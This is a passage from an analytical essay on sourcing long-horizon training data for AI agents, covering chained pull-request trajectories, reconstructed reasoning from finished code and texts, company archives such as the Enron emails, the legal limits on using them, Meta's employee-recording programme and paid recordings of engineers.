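S_t = B_t ⊕ Δ_(t−1)

Here B_t is the real code as it stood before pull request t, Δ_(t−1) is the agent's accumulated changes from the earlier stages, and ⊕ means applying those changes to the code. The agent therefore had to work with the consequences of its earlier decisions. This is an advantage over training on separate repairs, where the agent starts every task from code it has not changed.

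GLM-4.6 also graded the agent's changes from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the changes the human developers had merged. If the score was below 0.8, the agent received written feedback and could try again, up to three times. The researchers discarded trajectories that never reached 0.8 and used the remaining 239 for supervised fine-tuning of GLM-4.6. These averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls (actions such as editing a file or running a test).

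They tested the result on six benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified covers real software repairs, Toolathlon covers office and technical tasks that need many different tools, DS-1000 covers short data-analysis programs, and SciCode covers scientific computing problems. The other two, from τ²-bench, simulate customer service for a shop and an airline. The last column below excludes them.

| Training data for GLM-4.6 | Samples | SWE-bench Verified | Toolathlon | Average of all six | Average without customer service |
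|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 0.608 | 0.157 | 0.441 | 0.337 |
| Single pull requests | 2,786 | 0.166 | 0.120 | 0.315 | 0.209 |
| Chains in order of date | 600 | 0.616 | 0.213 | 0.425 | 0.389 |
| Chains linked by references | 239 | 0.632 | 0.231 | 0.475 | 0.386 |

Improving the average from 0.441 to 0.475 with 239 examples is impressive, but about four fifths of the gain comes from fourteen additional solved tasks. The model solved 25 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks instead of 17, a 47% relative increase, and 10 of SciCode's 65 problems instead of 4. The published tables don't show how much the scores vary between repeated runs. The airline score fell slightly, from 0.620 to 0.597.

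The paper concludes from the other rows that the logical links between pull requests matter, not just the length of the chain. The last column makes this doubtful. On the four coding and tool-use benchmarks, training on chains ordered by date worked as well as training on chains linked by references. The whole difference comes from the two customer-service simulations, where training on date-ordered chains made the model worse. It isn't obvious why links between pull requests should matter more for customer-service tasks, such as rebooking flights, than for coding.

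The comparison with single pull requests is hard to interpret too. The version trained on them had nearly twelve times as many samples, and its SWE-bench score fell from 0.608 to 0.166, which looks more like damage than a missing skill. Poor examples evidently do a lot of harm. In a separate experiment, training on 1,181 trajectories without the 0.8 filter gave a score of 0.090, compared with 0.618 for the same number of filtered trajectories. The researchers don't report whether the single pull requests passed the same filter. A fair test would train on equal numbers of tokens, filtered in the same way, and change only the links.

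A more basic limit on what the experiment shows about project records is that the model never imitated a human step. Human history supplied the order of the tasks and the answers to grade against, while the model wrote all the reasoning, mistakes and corrections. The agent also received an overview of the whole chain before it started, which the weather-station engineer did not have. Because the grader compares everything with code that developers merged, the data leaves out sensible designs that they tried and dropped.

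The trajectories are also short next to weeks of work. At 85,000 tokens, they are about 2.7 times as long as the software repairs that Shen and colleagues describe. Spread over twenty working days, 116 tool calls would come to fewer than six a day. The benchmarks in the table are also short, so they can't show how well the model would perform on a month-long project. On AgencyBench Code, a set of longer tasks with several rounds of instructions, the trained model scored 15.9, and the other models compared scored at most 11.9.

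The researchers tested the effect of length once, comparing trajectories averaging 59,000 tokens with longer versions of the same ones, averaging 85,000, in which the agent had completed more of each chain. The longer set improved scores on SWE-bench and τ²-bench by up to 8% in relative terms. This is some evidence that long examples help, but the test covers less than one doubling of length, and a month of work would need many more doublings. The chains stop at five pull requests because the agent succeeded too rarely at longer ones.

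## Can finished work and written retrospectives teach how a project is run?

Version histories save at least some steps as the work happens, but most projects leave only the finished product, sometimes with an account written later. Such material is far more plentiful than good histories, so it matters how much a model can learn from it about running a project, and whether developers can reconstruct the missing steps from it.

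### What the finished product gives away

A careful reader can infer some of the work from the result. The weather-station release contains an index that restores the old order of the output, and an experienced programmer might guess that a user had demanded it. But she would find no evidence in the release of the abandoned disk database.

*AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested AI agents on an easier version of this problem. It took 800 series of two to eight consecutive commits from ten Python projects, merged each series into one large change, and asked agents to sort the pieces back into the original commits. A score of 1 means the same grouping as the developer's, and 0 means no better than chance. The best of four agents, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 0.46, and the weakest scored 0.29. Developers can divide a change in several sensible ways, so a good grouping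 can score below 1. But the task was still much easier than recovering work that the developer deleted, because the agents had every piece in front of them and the score ignored the order of the commits.

### Medawar's complaint about scientific papers

In a BBC talk, the Nobel laureate Peter Medawar (1964) asked *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* and answered yes. He meant that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, not that they misreport facts. The usual paper presents its results as if the scientist had collected them without any expectations, and the author asks what they mean only in the discussion. Medawar argued that a scientist actually starts with a guess, which determines which observations matter, which methods she discards and which experiments she does. He wanted authors to put the discussion first.

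If Medawar is right, a model trained on papers practises deriving ideas from results, whereas a researcher has to use an idea to choose experiments. This problem is separate from missing detail. Medawar gave little evidence, though. He admitted to exaggerating and left later speakers to supply the facts. Many papers now state their hypothesis in the introduction, which weakens his complaint a little.

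Fifty years after Medawar criticized the scientific paper's format for sanitizing how scientists reach a conclusion, Howitt and Wilson (2014) took up his criticism in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”*. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Why science needs to talk about failure*, blames a research culture that rewards only success. Some data now supports Medawar's criticism too. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) presents a dataset built from the commit histories of research code, which contain successive changes to methods and experiments, including decisions missing from the final papers.

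### What people write about their projects

Some documents describe the process on purpose. They differ mainly in when people write them.

| Document | When people write it | What it preserves | What it usually loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design document | Before the work | The options and the reasons for choosing one | What happened once the work began |
| Laboratory notebook | During the work | Dates, failed experiments, what the researcher knew that day | Much of the reasoning between entries |
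| Incident postmortem | Soon after a failure | The causes, a detailed timeline, warnings | Ordinary decisions, since it covers hours or days rather than the whole project |
| Account of a failed project | After the project ends | The causes as the author sees them | The evidence that once made the plan look sensible |
| Memoir or case study | Months or years later | Strategy, turning points, the people involved | Small decisions, exact timing, dead ends that make a dull story |

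A good notebook comes close to a project record, but researchers rarely publish theirs. Documents that people write afterwards are easier to find but less complete.

Suppose the weather-station engineer writes a short account on day 21. She explains that the package crashed because it merged all stations at once, that she first suspected the file reader, and that a disk database proved too slow. She also advises anyone starting similar work to ask large users about output order, which could save another team three days. But the account reduces seven days of abandoned work to two clauses, and it gives the true cause before the false one. A model trained to predict this text sees the wrong guess after the true cause, so it gets no practice at the decision the engineer faced on day 4.

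Because of hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, so they judge early decisions by information nobody had at the time.

Retrospectives are still useful for learning causes, strategy and warnings. A model that has read a thousand postmortems probably knows that teams should test their backups, but it is less clear whether it would schedule the test in week two of its own project. Reed's example of Claude writing well about the card game Dominion but playing it badly suggests that such knowledge may not carry over into action. There is little direct evidence on how much postmortems improve agents, and researchers have put more effort into generating the missing steps.

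### Reconstructing how a program was written

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, tried to generate those steps for entire programs. They collected about 300,000 GitHub repositories and had a language model, Qwen3-30B, write a plausible account of how someone built each one:

1. The model reads the whole finished repository and plays a lead programmer. It writes a requirements document, decides in what order to create the files and hands each file to an assistant.
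2. The model also plays the assistants. Each one thinks about its file, reads any other files it needs, thinks again and writes the code.
3. The researchers replace the simulated contents of every file that an assistant reads or writes with the real contents.
4. For each passage of thinking, the model drafts two alternatives. The researchers keep an alternative if it lowers the perplexity of the real code. They repeat this for three rounds.

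In symbols, step 4 looks for the thinking z that makes the real code x most probable:

z* = argmax_z log p(x | z)

The code, folder structure and file dependencies are therefore real, but the model invents the requirements, the order of the work and all the reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues complain that finished code hides trial-and-error debugging, but their method does not restore that debugging or invent any failures. The simulated assistants can only read and write, so they never run a test or see an error message, and each file appears once, in its final form. By comparison, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, describes how a real agent's trajectory can preserve a failed test, the edit that follows and the successful rerun.

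The reconstructed projects are also small. The average repository has about 4,900 tokens of code, probably a few hundred lines, and becomes a trajectory of about 12,100 tokens, well under half the length of the software repairs that Shen and colleagues describe.

To test the data, the team continued pretraining Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on 20 billion tokens. Three versions shared 88% of their data and differed in the other 12%, which was raw code, reconstructed trajectories, or reconstructed trajectories with the refined thinking from step 4. The team compared these with a fourth model trained on ProLong, an existing data mix. All scores are out of 100.

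| Benchmark | ProLong mix | Raw code | Reconstructed | Reconstructed and refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 16.46 | 34.76 | 36.59 | 37.20 |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 29.38 | 34.16 | 34.51 | 36.46 |
| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 30.52 | 27.37 | 31.05 | 30.26 |
| Ruler (long texts), 16,000 tokens | 83.61 | 86.90 | 87.50 | 87.10 |
| Ruler, 32,000 tokens | 81.77 | 83.20 | 84.00 | 84.40 |
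| Ruler, 64,000 tokens | 57.10 | 61.00 | 58.10 | 61.80 |
| Helmet (long texts), 16,000 tokens | 60.17 | 60.41 | 61.56 | 61.99 |
| Helmet, 32,000 tokens | 61.57 | 60.98 | 62.03 | 62.65 |
| Helmet, 64,000 tokens | 58.10 | 57.13 | 57.32 | 57.84 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 66.69 | 66.27 | 66.00 | 67.03 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 36.91 | 35.78 | 36.32 | 36.85 |
| GSM-8k (school maths) | 59.67 | 61.94 | 61.94 | 60.96 |
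| MATH (competition maths) | 1.64 | 2.18 | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| APTBench (agent skills) | – | 29.02 | 30.10 | 29.65 |

The refined version beats raw code on 13 of the 14 rows, which is encouraging, but the gains are modest, from 0.2 to 2.9 points. On HumanEval, the model trained on the refined version solves 61 of 164 problems, compared with 57 for the model trained on raw code. Zeng and colleagues give one score per model, so it is unclear which differences would hold up in a second training run.

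The evidence on planning is mixed. On APTBench's test of planning a software fix, the score rose from 37.04 with raw code to 40.74 with reconstructed trajectories. On open-ended research plans, it fell from 16.11 to 13.42, and to 10.40 with refined thinking.

The refinement may explain part of this. A passage of thinking scores well if it makes the code easy to predict, and the surest way to do that is to state what the code contains. In one example, the original plan for a small database page mentioned caching the results. After two rounds of refinement, it specified a five-minute limit and the exact format of each line of output. The model could see these details in the finished code, but an engineer who hasn't written the code yet has to choose them.

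### Reconstructing the thinking behind texts

Zeng and colleagues took their refinement method from *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to stories, essays and other writing. Wang, Que and colleagues produced 20,000 thinking trajectories for existing texts and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them, together with public examples of reasoning about maths, code and science. AI judges gave the model an average of 71.8 on WritingBench, a test of professional and creative writing, against 62.7 for a version trained without the new data. That version lacked both the texts and the thinking, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. A better comparison is with a version trained on the texts and the first, unrefined draft of the thinking, which scored 68.0.

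The researchers had also prompted the generator to include phrases such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Without these, the literature and arts score fell from 70.6 to 62.0, so models seem to learn something even from invented second thoughts.

*COIG-Writer* (2025) had a hundred university students work backwards from published Chinese texts to a plausible prompt and an account of the writer's decisions, which yielded 1,665 examples. In Chinese, human judges preferred a model trained on these plus 20,000 general examples to one trained only on the general examples in 62.75% of comparisons. A model trained only on the 1,665 examples beat the general-only model in 35.78%. In English, the mixed model won 46.46% of the time. None of the five models was trained on the same Chinese texts without the students' reasoning, so the results can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the texts. The students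 also had to guess at the writers' decisions, since they had not written the texts.

The largest gains come from maths. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a web page as the compressed result of somebody's thinking. They had GPT-4o-mini add the missing background and reasoning to maths pages, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the expanded text. It solved 25.4% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 5.7% for a model trained on the raw pages. A model trained on step-by-step paraphrases solved 19.4%, so about 70% of the gain did not require reconstructing anyone's thoughts.

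In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft added a simulated expert's reflections after each training document. With 100 billion training tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.9% on five tests, against 26.2% for a model trained on ordinary documents, although the first model's training data included only about a third as many documents. The reflections are a reader's thoughts about a finished text, so they reveal little about how the author wrote it. They were generated by Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason, so the new model may have learned partly by imitating it.

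The longest reconstructions in this group expand research papers. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes taking 1.8 million papers and adding a writing request, a plan, a deliberation before every section and a review before the abstract. Between 2% and 3% of the results exceed 84,000 tokens. These training examples are long, but they follow the order of the printed paper, the order Medawar objected to.

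### Does knowing the ending spoil the reasoning?

All these methods depend on the hypothesis, stated explicitly in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), that it is generally easier to work out the idea behind a known solution than to discover it. The paper also acknowledges that ideas found in hindsight may not be good ones to teach a model that must work forwards.

Studies of shorter problems justify the worry. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that a model shown the answer often justifies it instead of deriving it. Telling the model to avoid the answer reduced the word overlap between its reasoning and the answer, but made the writing process depend more on the answer, because the model had to keep track of what to avoid. Zeng and colleagues use much the same instruction in their prompt,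 which forbids any mention of the finished code and tells the model to write as if it were solving the problem for the first time.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on eight models from four families. Models did worse on maths when trained on reasoning they had written with the answer in view than when trained on reasoning written without it. Filtering out the examples that stated the answer early reversed most of this loss, but not all of it.

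Two projects try to keep the finished result from shaping the reconstructed research process. *Structure Liberates* (2026) generated one set of trajectories from a paper and the works it cites, and another with the paper hidden. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) used one model to generate 1,170 trajectories that lead to real papers and proposals, and a second to check that the first had not leaked the result.

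The obvious remedy for maths problems is to have the model reason without seeing the answer, but this isn't possible for a month-long project that no model can yet complete. That leaves a choice between training on the finished work alone and training on a reconstruction of how it was done. The evidence favours reconstructions, which have produced gains over raw text and code, though some of those gains are small.

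### Textbooks, case studies and practice

People learn about projects from documents. Business students read case studies, doctors read case reports, and engineers read accident investigations. Ruan and colleagues point out that people learn efficiently from the same compressed texts that models read, and suggest this is because people reason about a text as they read it. The maths results above are fair evidence that models can also benefit from such reasoning.

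The usual reply, as in Newman's example of long multiplication, is that readers also bring years of practice. An engineer who has abandoned several of her own designs can imagine the four days behind the words "too slow". A model may have read more case studies than any engineer, but it lacks that experience unless its training included attempts at similar work. If this is right, agents should learn more from postmortems after practising on tasks than before, which would be easy to test with two copies of the same model.

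Practice would not restore facts that the documents lack. For the weather-station project, each source would supply roughly the following.

| Moment | Finished code | The engineer's retrospective | Reconstruction from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 4: the memory graph is flat and she drops her first guess | Nothing | A clause, after the true cause | Nothing, because the assistants never run the program |
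| Day 9: the database version is six times slower | Nothing | "Too slow", perhaps with the figure | At best an invented alternative, rejected without a measurement |
| Day 10: she chooses time slices | The slices | Her reason, tidied up | A plausible reason that fits the slices |
| Day 14: a user demands the old order | A setting and an index | A warning to ask users first | A requirement known from day 1 |

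A model that had both the code and the retrospective could write a reconstruction that includes the real dead ends, and with a few dated notes, it could put them in the right order. Better models will write more convincing reconstructions from code alone, but they won't recover the day 9 measurement, because the code contains no trace of it.

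## Can companies' private project records be used for training?

If the weather-station engineer had worked for a company, the day 9 measurement would probably have survived, because she would have posted it in a chat channel or added it to the crash ticket. Companies hold records like these for a huge number of projects, but they have strong reasons not to share them, and the law often forbids it.

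### What a company keeps

The invented project would leave traces in several systems.

| Record | What it would preserve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket tracker | The crash report, each change of status, the original time estimate | Why the estimate was wrong |
| Chat | The flat memory graph on day 4, the sixfold slowdown on day 9 | Anything people said aloud |
| Email | The customer's demand on day 14, in the customer's own words | The team's first reaction to it |
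| Design review | The choice between the database and time slices, with colleagues' objections | Options that nobody wrote down |
| Meeting recording | The twenty-minute call on day 10 | What she had worked out before the call |
| Private code and build logs | Every failed run, including the library that would not install on day 7 | What she hoped each run would show |

Nearly every entry has a date and an author, so a developer could merge the six sources into one ordered account. The result would be closer to a project record than anything in the public archives, mainly because it includes the abandoned work and the reasons people gave at the time. Joining the sources takes effort, since people rarely say in a chat message which ticket it belongs to. Companies also delete many of their records. In 2023 a US federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve staff chats for an antitrust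 case, having let many of them disappear after 24 hours by default.

Large companies probably have enough projects to be a useful source of training data. A company with 10,000 engineers in teams of five, each team finishing four three-month projects a year, would complete 8,000 projects a year and 80,000 in a decade. That is eight times the 10,000 records in the earlier optimistic example, though far short of a million.

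### The Enron emails

The best-known public archive of company records came from Enron, the US energy trader that collapsed in December 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission collected Enron employees' email while investigating whether companies had manipulated electricity prices in the western United States, and put the messages online in 2003. Universities then cleaned the collection and shared it with other researchers.

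*The Enron Corpus* (Klimt and Yang, 2004) counts 619,446 messages in the mailboxes of 158 people, or 200,399 after removing duplicates. Researchers have used the emails to test spam filters, sort email into folders automatically and study who talks to whom inside a company. The Pile, a public collection of training text that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, includes 0.88 gibibytes of Enron mail. That is somewhere above 200 million tokens, as much text as a couple of hundred project records of a million tokens each.

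VEnron, a dataset built from the archive, comes close to showing how a piece of work developed. Enron's staff emailed spreadsheets to each other as they revised them, and VEnron contains 7,294 of these attachments, sorted into 360 groups that each hold successive versions of the same spreadsheet. The groups average about twenty versions, and the surrounding emails sometimes explain a change.

The Enron emails have serious limits as project records. The 158 people whose mailboxes they come from, many of them senior managers, were less than 1% of Enron's staff, so most projects appear only when someone reported on them to a manager. The version that most researchers use has no attachments. Energy trading in 2001 is also not much like a software project or a clinical trial today.

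Enron's employees did not agree to the release or use of their emails. Some later asked for their messages to be removed, and the researchers who maintain the corpus deleted them. Ten years after the release, the software company Nuix still found more than 10,000 items of private information in one widely used version, including credit card numbers, Social Security numbers and medical details.

### Secrets and contracts

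A company that sells its project archive could put its trade secrets at risk. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive has a similar condition. A company can share a secret with an AI developer under a non-disclosure agreement without losing protection. But if the secret then appears in the trained model's output to the developer's customers, the company may struggle to regain protection.

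Failed attempts can be trade secrets too. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US state law on the subject, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. A competitor who reads that research avoids paying to repeat it. Companies therefore have a strong reason to hide the failed attempts that would make their project records useful for training.

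Much of an archive also contains other people's confidential information. A consulting firm's files on a client's factory are subject to its agreement with that client, and so are the engineer's emails with the customer who wanted the old output order. The firm would have to get permission from each of them or remove their material.

Individuals face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI, working through the data firm Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs. The contractors were told to remove confidential material first, which left each of them to judge what a former employer would consider confidential. The employer usually owns the document anyway. The files were also finished documents, so even a complete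 set would show little of how the work was done.

Suppliers' contracts also limit training on companies' project records. Companies already send AI developers much project material when they use AI tools at work, but Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on customers' content, and OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default. The terms for individual users are looser. In 2025 the chat service Slack changed its terms to bar outside developers from using data obtained through its programming interface to train large language models. A company can still export its own messages and license them, but an AI developer can't collect training data through a Slack app installed by thousands of companies.

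### Personal data and monitoring

Project records contain a lot of personal data, such as who said what and who made mistakes. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of such data and must separately justify any use that differs from the original purpose. Training a model on chat messages that employees wrote to fix a bug would be such a use.

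Companies in Europe can rarely rely on employees' consent to train on project records. The EU's data-protection authorities concluded in 2017 that employees can almost never refuse freely, because they depend on their employer. A company could instead argue that its legitimate interests outweigh those of its staff. The European Data Protection Board accepted in 2024 that this argument can sometimes justify training AI models, provided that the developer needs the data and the people concerned could reasonably expect the use. It also said that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous.

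Recording people as they work is even harder. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring employees, including with software that logged inactivity and regularly took screenshots of their computers. German law gives works councils, which a company's employees elect to represent them, a say over any technical system that can monitor staff.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* (2026) lists California, Connecticut and Delaware among the states that require written notice of electronic monitoring. An employer that gives notice can usually record what happens on its own computers, which is why the largest known attempt to collect training data this way took place in the United States.

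### Copyright and reproduced text

In the United States, employers normally own what employees write as part of their job, so copyright in staff emails and code is rarely a problem. Freelancers keep their rights unless they sign them over. A company's records will also contain customers' documents, licensed manuals and pasted articles, whose copyright often belongs to others.

Recent rulings suggest that how a developer obtains the material matters a great deal. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training on legally bought books was fair use, a US exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. Courts would probably have little sympathy for a developer that trained on a stolen company archive. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), another judge rejected a start-up's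 claim of fair use because it had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool. Many licensors would worry about similar competition, since an agent trained on their projects could end up doing their work for their customers.

Models sometimes reproduce their training data. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that the open model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile, its training dataset, and that memorisation rose with model size and the number of times a passage appeared. Email archives repeat many passages because replies usually quote earlier messages. Other researchers showed that models trained on the Pile could complete some Enron employees' email addresses when given the text that came before them.

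Courts disagree about whether text memorised by a model counts as a copy. A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce. In the same month, the High Court in London held that an image model that doesn't store the pictures it learned from is not an infringing copy of them. A company worried about its secrets will care less about this question, because a leaked price list would harm it however the court ruled.

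### Meta records its own staff

In April 2026 Meta tried to collect work records from its employees. Its Model Capability Initiative captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on the work computers of US staff. Meta said that agents meant to help people with everyday tasks on computers need "real examples of how people actually use them", such as clicking buttons and navigating dropdown menus. According to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*, the company said that it would use the data only to train models and that managers could not see it.

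The tool recorded more than dropdown menus. *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history* (Jacobs) describes internal documents, first reported by Reuters, that list more than 200 apps and websites. The tool also captured emails and chats that colleagues abroad sent to recorded employees, and Meta told those colleagues about this. Staff who analysed the software said it logged code changes, browsing history and clipboard use. Meta's spokesperson Dave Arnold called their claims "fundamentally inaccurate" without addressing the technical details.

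Employees objected from the start. Two days after the recording began, Meta told them that it would cut about 10% of its workforce, and some feared that they were training their replacements. Others worried that the screenshots would capture passwords, immigration forms and credit card numbers. When an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "There is no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop", according to a Verge report quoted in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Mint's *‘Eye of Sauron’, ‘super uncomfortable’* reports that he also dismissed the idea that the recordings might leak, calling them "tightly controlled data".

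Meta relaxed the programme in early June, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. By then a petition against the programme had more than 1,500 signatures, according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta workers can opt out of being tracked at work*, a republished BBC report. People Matters' *Meta adds 30-minute pause option to employee tracking programme after backlash* adds that some employees could ask for a full exemption, including remote workers with slow connections and people who handled sensitive material. The software had been using so much data that some employees used up a month's home internet allowance in a few days.

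An employee then filed a high-priority incident report saying that staff could open the programme's databases. Outlook Business's *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026) reports that Meta learned of the flaw on 18 June and that its first fix failed. Meta paused the whole programme on 22 June. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that the exposed material included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

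In September the programme was still suspended, and the petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Meta said employees could choose whether to take part if the programme returned. The company has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and Token Runner found conflicting accounts.

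Meta's recordings might have contained some long projects, though Meta never described the programme as a way to learn them. The programme ran for about nine weeks, long enough to capture two four-week projects per person. If 20,000 people had recorded throughout, Meta would have had up to 40,000 month-long stretches of work. To turn these into project records, someone would still have to work out which clicks belonged to which project, and the tool could not capture what people were thinking. Meta might want to try because, as one employee expected, the recordings could teach an agent which dropdown to click, which document to paste the result into and what to do next.

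### Buying the files of failed start-ups

A company that is closing has fewer secrets to protect and needs cash, so some start-ups now sell their archives. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups shut down, runs a marketplace called Asset Hub for their code, Slack messages and email. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, which summarises a Forbes investigation, reports nearly 100 deals in a year at $10,000 to $100,000 each. Futurism's *Whale Fall* says founders recovered more than $1 million in total. If the total was not much higher, the average deal brought in little more than $10,000, so most archives probably sold near the bottom of the range.

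In the best-documented case, the transcription company cielo24 sold an archive covering 13 years of Slack messages, Jira tickets and email, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, which reprints much of the Forbes report. Such an archive could contain dozens of long projects, with their delays and changes of plan. SimpleClosure says that it removes all personally identifiable information before a sale. Employees who wrote the messages have little say. US bankruptcy law, for example, has a safeguard for sales of personal information, but it covers customers, not employees, and many start-ups close without going to court.

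Many buyers use the old messages and files in these archives to make simulated workplaces realistic, and don't necessarily train on the records themselves. Agents practise in these workplaces by reinforcement learning. An agent might have to find an invoice in cielo24's email, which teaches it what a messy inbox looks like but doesn't require it to follow a project for three months.

Project records from failed companies can still be useful for training, although Futurism asks whether an AI should learn business from such companies. A start-up can run its software projects well and still run out of customers, and bad decisions are useful examples if the record shows what they led to. But a closing company's record often stops before the outcome is known. A product redesign that the team abandoned because the money ran out looks much like one that they abandoned because it didn't work.

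The year's sales would also have yielded only 5,000 project records, even if each of the 100 companies had finished 50 projects of a month or more, a generous assumption for a start-up. Nobody has documented comparable sales by large companies that are still in business, whose archives are far bigger.

### What the workarounds lose

Removing sensitive details is the easiest workaround. Suppose on day 9 the engineer writes to a colleague that the database version takes six times as long on Nordmet's archive, and that Nordmet will leave if the June import is late. A cautious editor would delete the client's name, the date and perhaps the figure, since competitors could use them. The edited message would show only that the new version is slower on some archive and that some client may leave at some point. A model can't learn from this whether the engineer was right to give up on day 10, because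 that depended on how slow the database was and how much time she had left.

Consistent replacement works better. The editor can give Nordmet the same invented name throughout the archive and shift every date by the same number of weeks, which keeps the order of events and the intervals between them. The protection is weaker, because a reader who knows the industry may recognise the client from the story. EU law also generally still treats the edited records as personal data if someone can link them back to the people involved. Companies' assurances about removing content can also be vague. Graham Turner, of the news site Digit, quotes an assurance to Meta staff that the recording software stripped out content "as much as is possible".

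A licence keeps the detail, since the AI developer can promise secrecy and limit who sees the data. But it covers only what the seller has the right to share, so the emails from clients may have to come out, and with them the reasons for many changes of plan. A licence is also hard to reverse. The developer can delete its copy of the archive when the agreement ends, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. Companies with the most valuable projects have the least need for the money, so the records on sale may be a poor sample. (Paying people to run fictional companies avoids most of these problems, because there are no real clients to protect.)

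A company can also train a model on its own archive and keep both in-house, so nothing goes to competitors and names, figures and dates can stay intact. Google's DIDACT, the tool trained on its programmers' logs, shows that this works for single steps such as repairing a build. The company still has to comply with personal-data law, and it can train only on its own projects, which may be enough for a company of Google's size but not for a firm of fifty people.

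Cost is another problem. Patel's argument that developers can afford inefficient training depends on spreading the expense over billions of uses, but only the company's own staff would use a private model. The company could spend less by further training an existing model on its archive, though a skill learned this way would stay inside that company.

A model trained on a company's private records can reveal things to the wrong people even if only employees use it. A search tool can check whether an employee may open a file, but a model trained on the whole archive has no such check on what it learned, and might repeat a manager's private assessment to anyone who asks. The safest training set leaves out salary discussions, legal advice and personnel files, but it also loses some of the reasons for decisions. For example, a project may have stalled in week three because its best engineer was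 about to be dismissed.

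## What does it cost to buy expert work records and training environments?

An AI developer that can't obtain companies' old records can pay people to make new ones. Suppliers of expert labour offer recordings of professionals at work. They also offer training environments, in which a model practises by reinforcement learning.

Of the two products, only recordings give a developer records of human projects. Experts build the training environments and write the tasks, but the model produces the trajectories. A supplier may ask a second expert to solve a hard task without help, to prove that it is possible, and a recording of that attempt would be a human trajectory. It would usually cover only hours of work.

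### Recording engineers at work

In *The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026), independent researcher Yelin Kim sets out a plan for recording software engineers. Kim argues that the knowledge behind most engineering decisions passes between people before anyone types a request to an AI assistant. In one example, an engineer has to set up a program on a new group of servers, which her colleagues enlarged the previous Tuesday without updating the documentation. If she attended the meeting where they discussed the change, she tells the assistant and the job succeeds. Otherwise, the assistant relies on the documentation and the job fails, perhaps without anyone noticing. A log of her session would include the failure but not its cause.

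Kim therefore wants recordings of colleagues' conversations as well as their work with AI, and calls these recordings triadic data because each involves at least two people and an AI system.

The first part of the plan records one engineer at a time as she works on a real bug or feature. Software captures her screen, editor and commands. Within 30 minutes of finishing, she watches the recording and explains what she was thinking. Kim argues that this disturbs the work much less than asking people to think aloud as they go, and cites four decades of similar interviews in research on how people use computers. The buyer receives a timed log of edits, the matching video, the interview transcript, the final code change and notes on each step.

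The half-hour limit should reduce the hindsight that distorts written retrospectives. In an interview at the end of day 4, the weather-station engineer would describe dropping her first hypothesis without yet knowing the true cause, which she found on day 5. Some hindsight would remain, because she would know how that day's four-hour session turned out.

Most of Kim's sessions would last one to four hours, with a minority running longer. Kim estimates that a four-hour session with its interview would cost on the order of $1,000. Covering a month of work in four-hour sessions would take about 42 consecutive sessions on the same project, which Kim's plan does not include.

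### Simulated companies

The second part of the plan would produce something closer to a project record. Kim proposes setting up fictional companies, with invented products, customers and office politics, and staffing them with experienced professionals in their usual roles. Teams of four to six people, such as engineers, a product manager, a designer and a data scientist, would spend one to three weeks on a loosely specified assignment. They would use ordinary chat, video calls and code hosting, all recorded with their consent.

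One such project would produce hundreds of messages, dozens of document revisions, the code history, and a log of decisions. It would also preserve the links between them, so a model could follow a chat discussion into a design document, then a ticket, a pull request and a reviewer's objection. A developer who buys a failed start-up's archive has to guess at most of those links. The fictional setting also avoids nearly all the confidentiality problems that keep real companies from selling their records.

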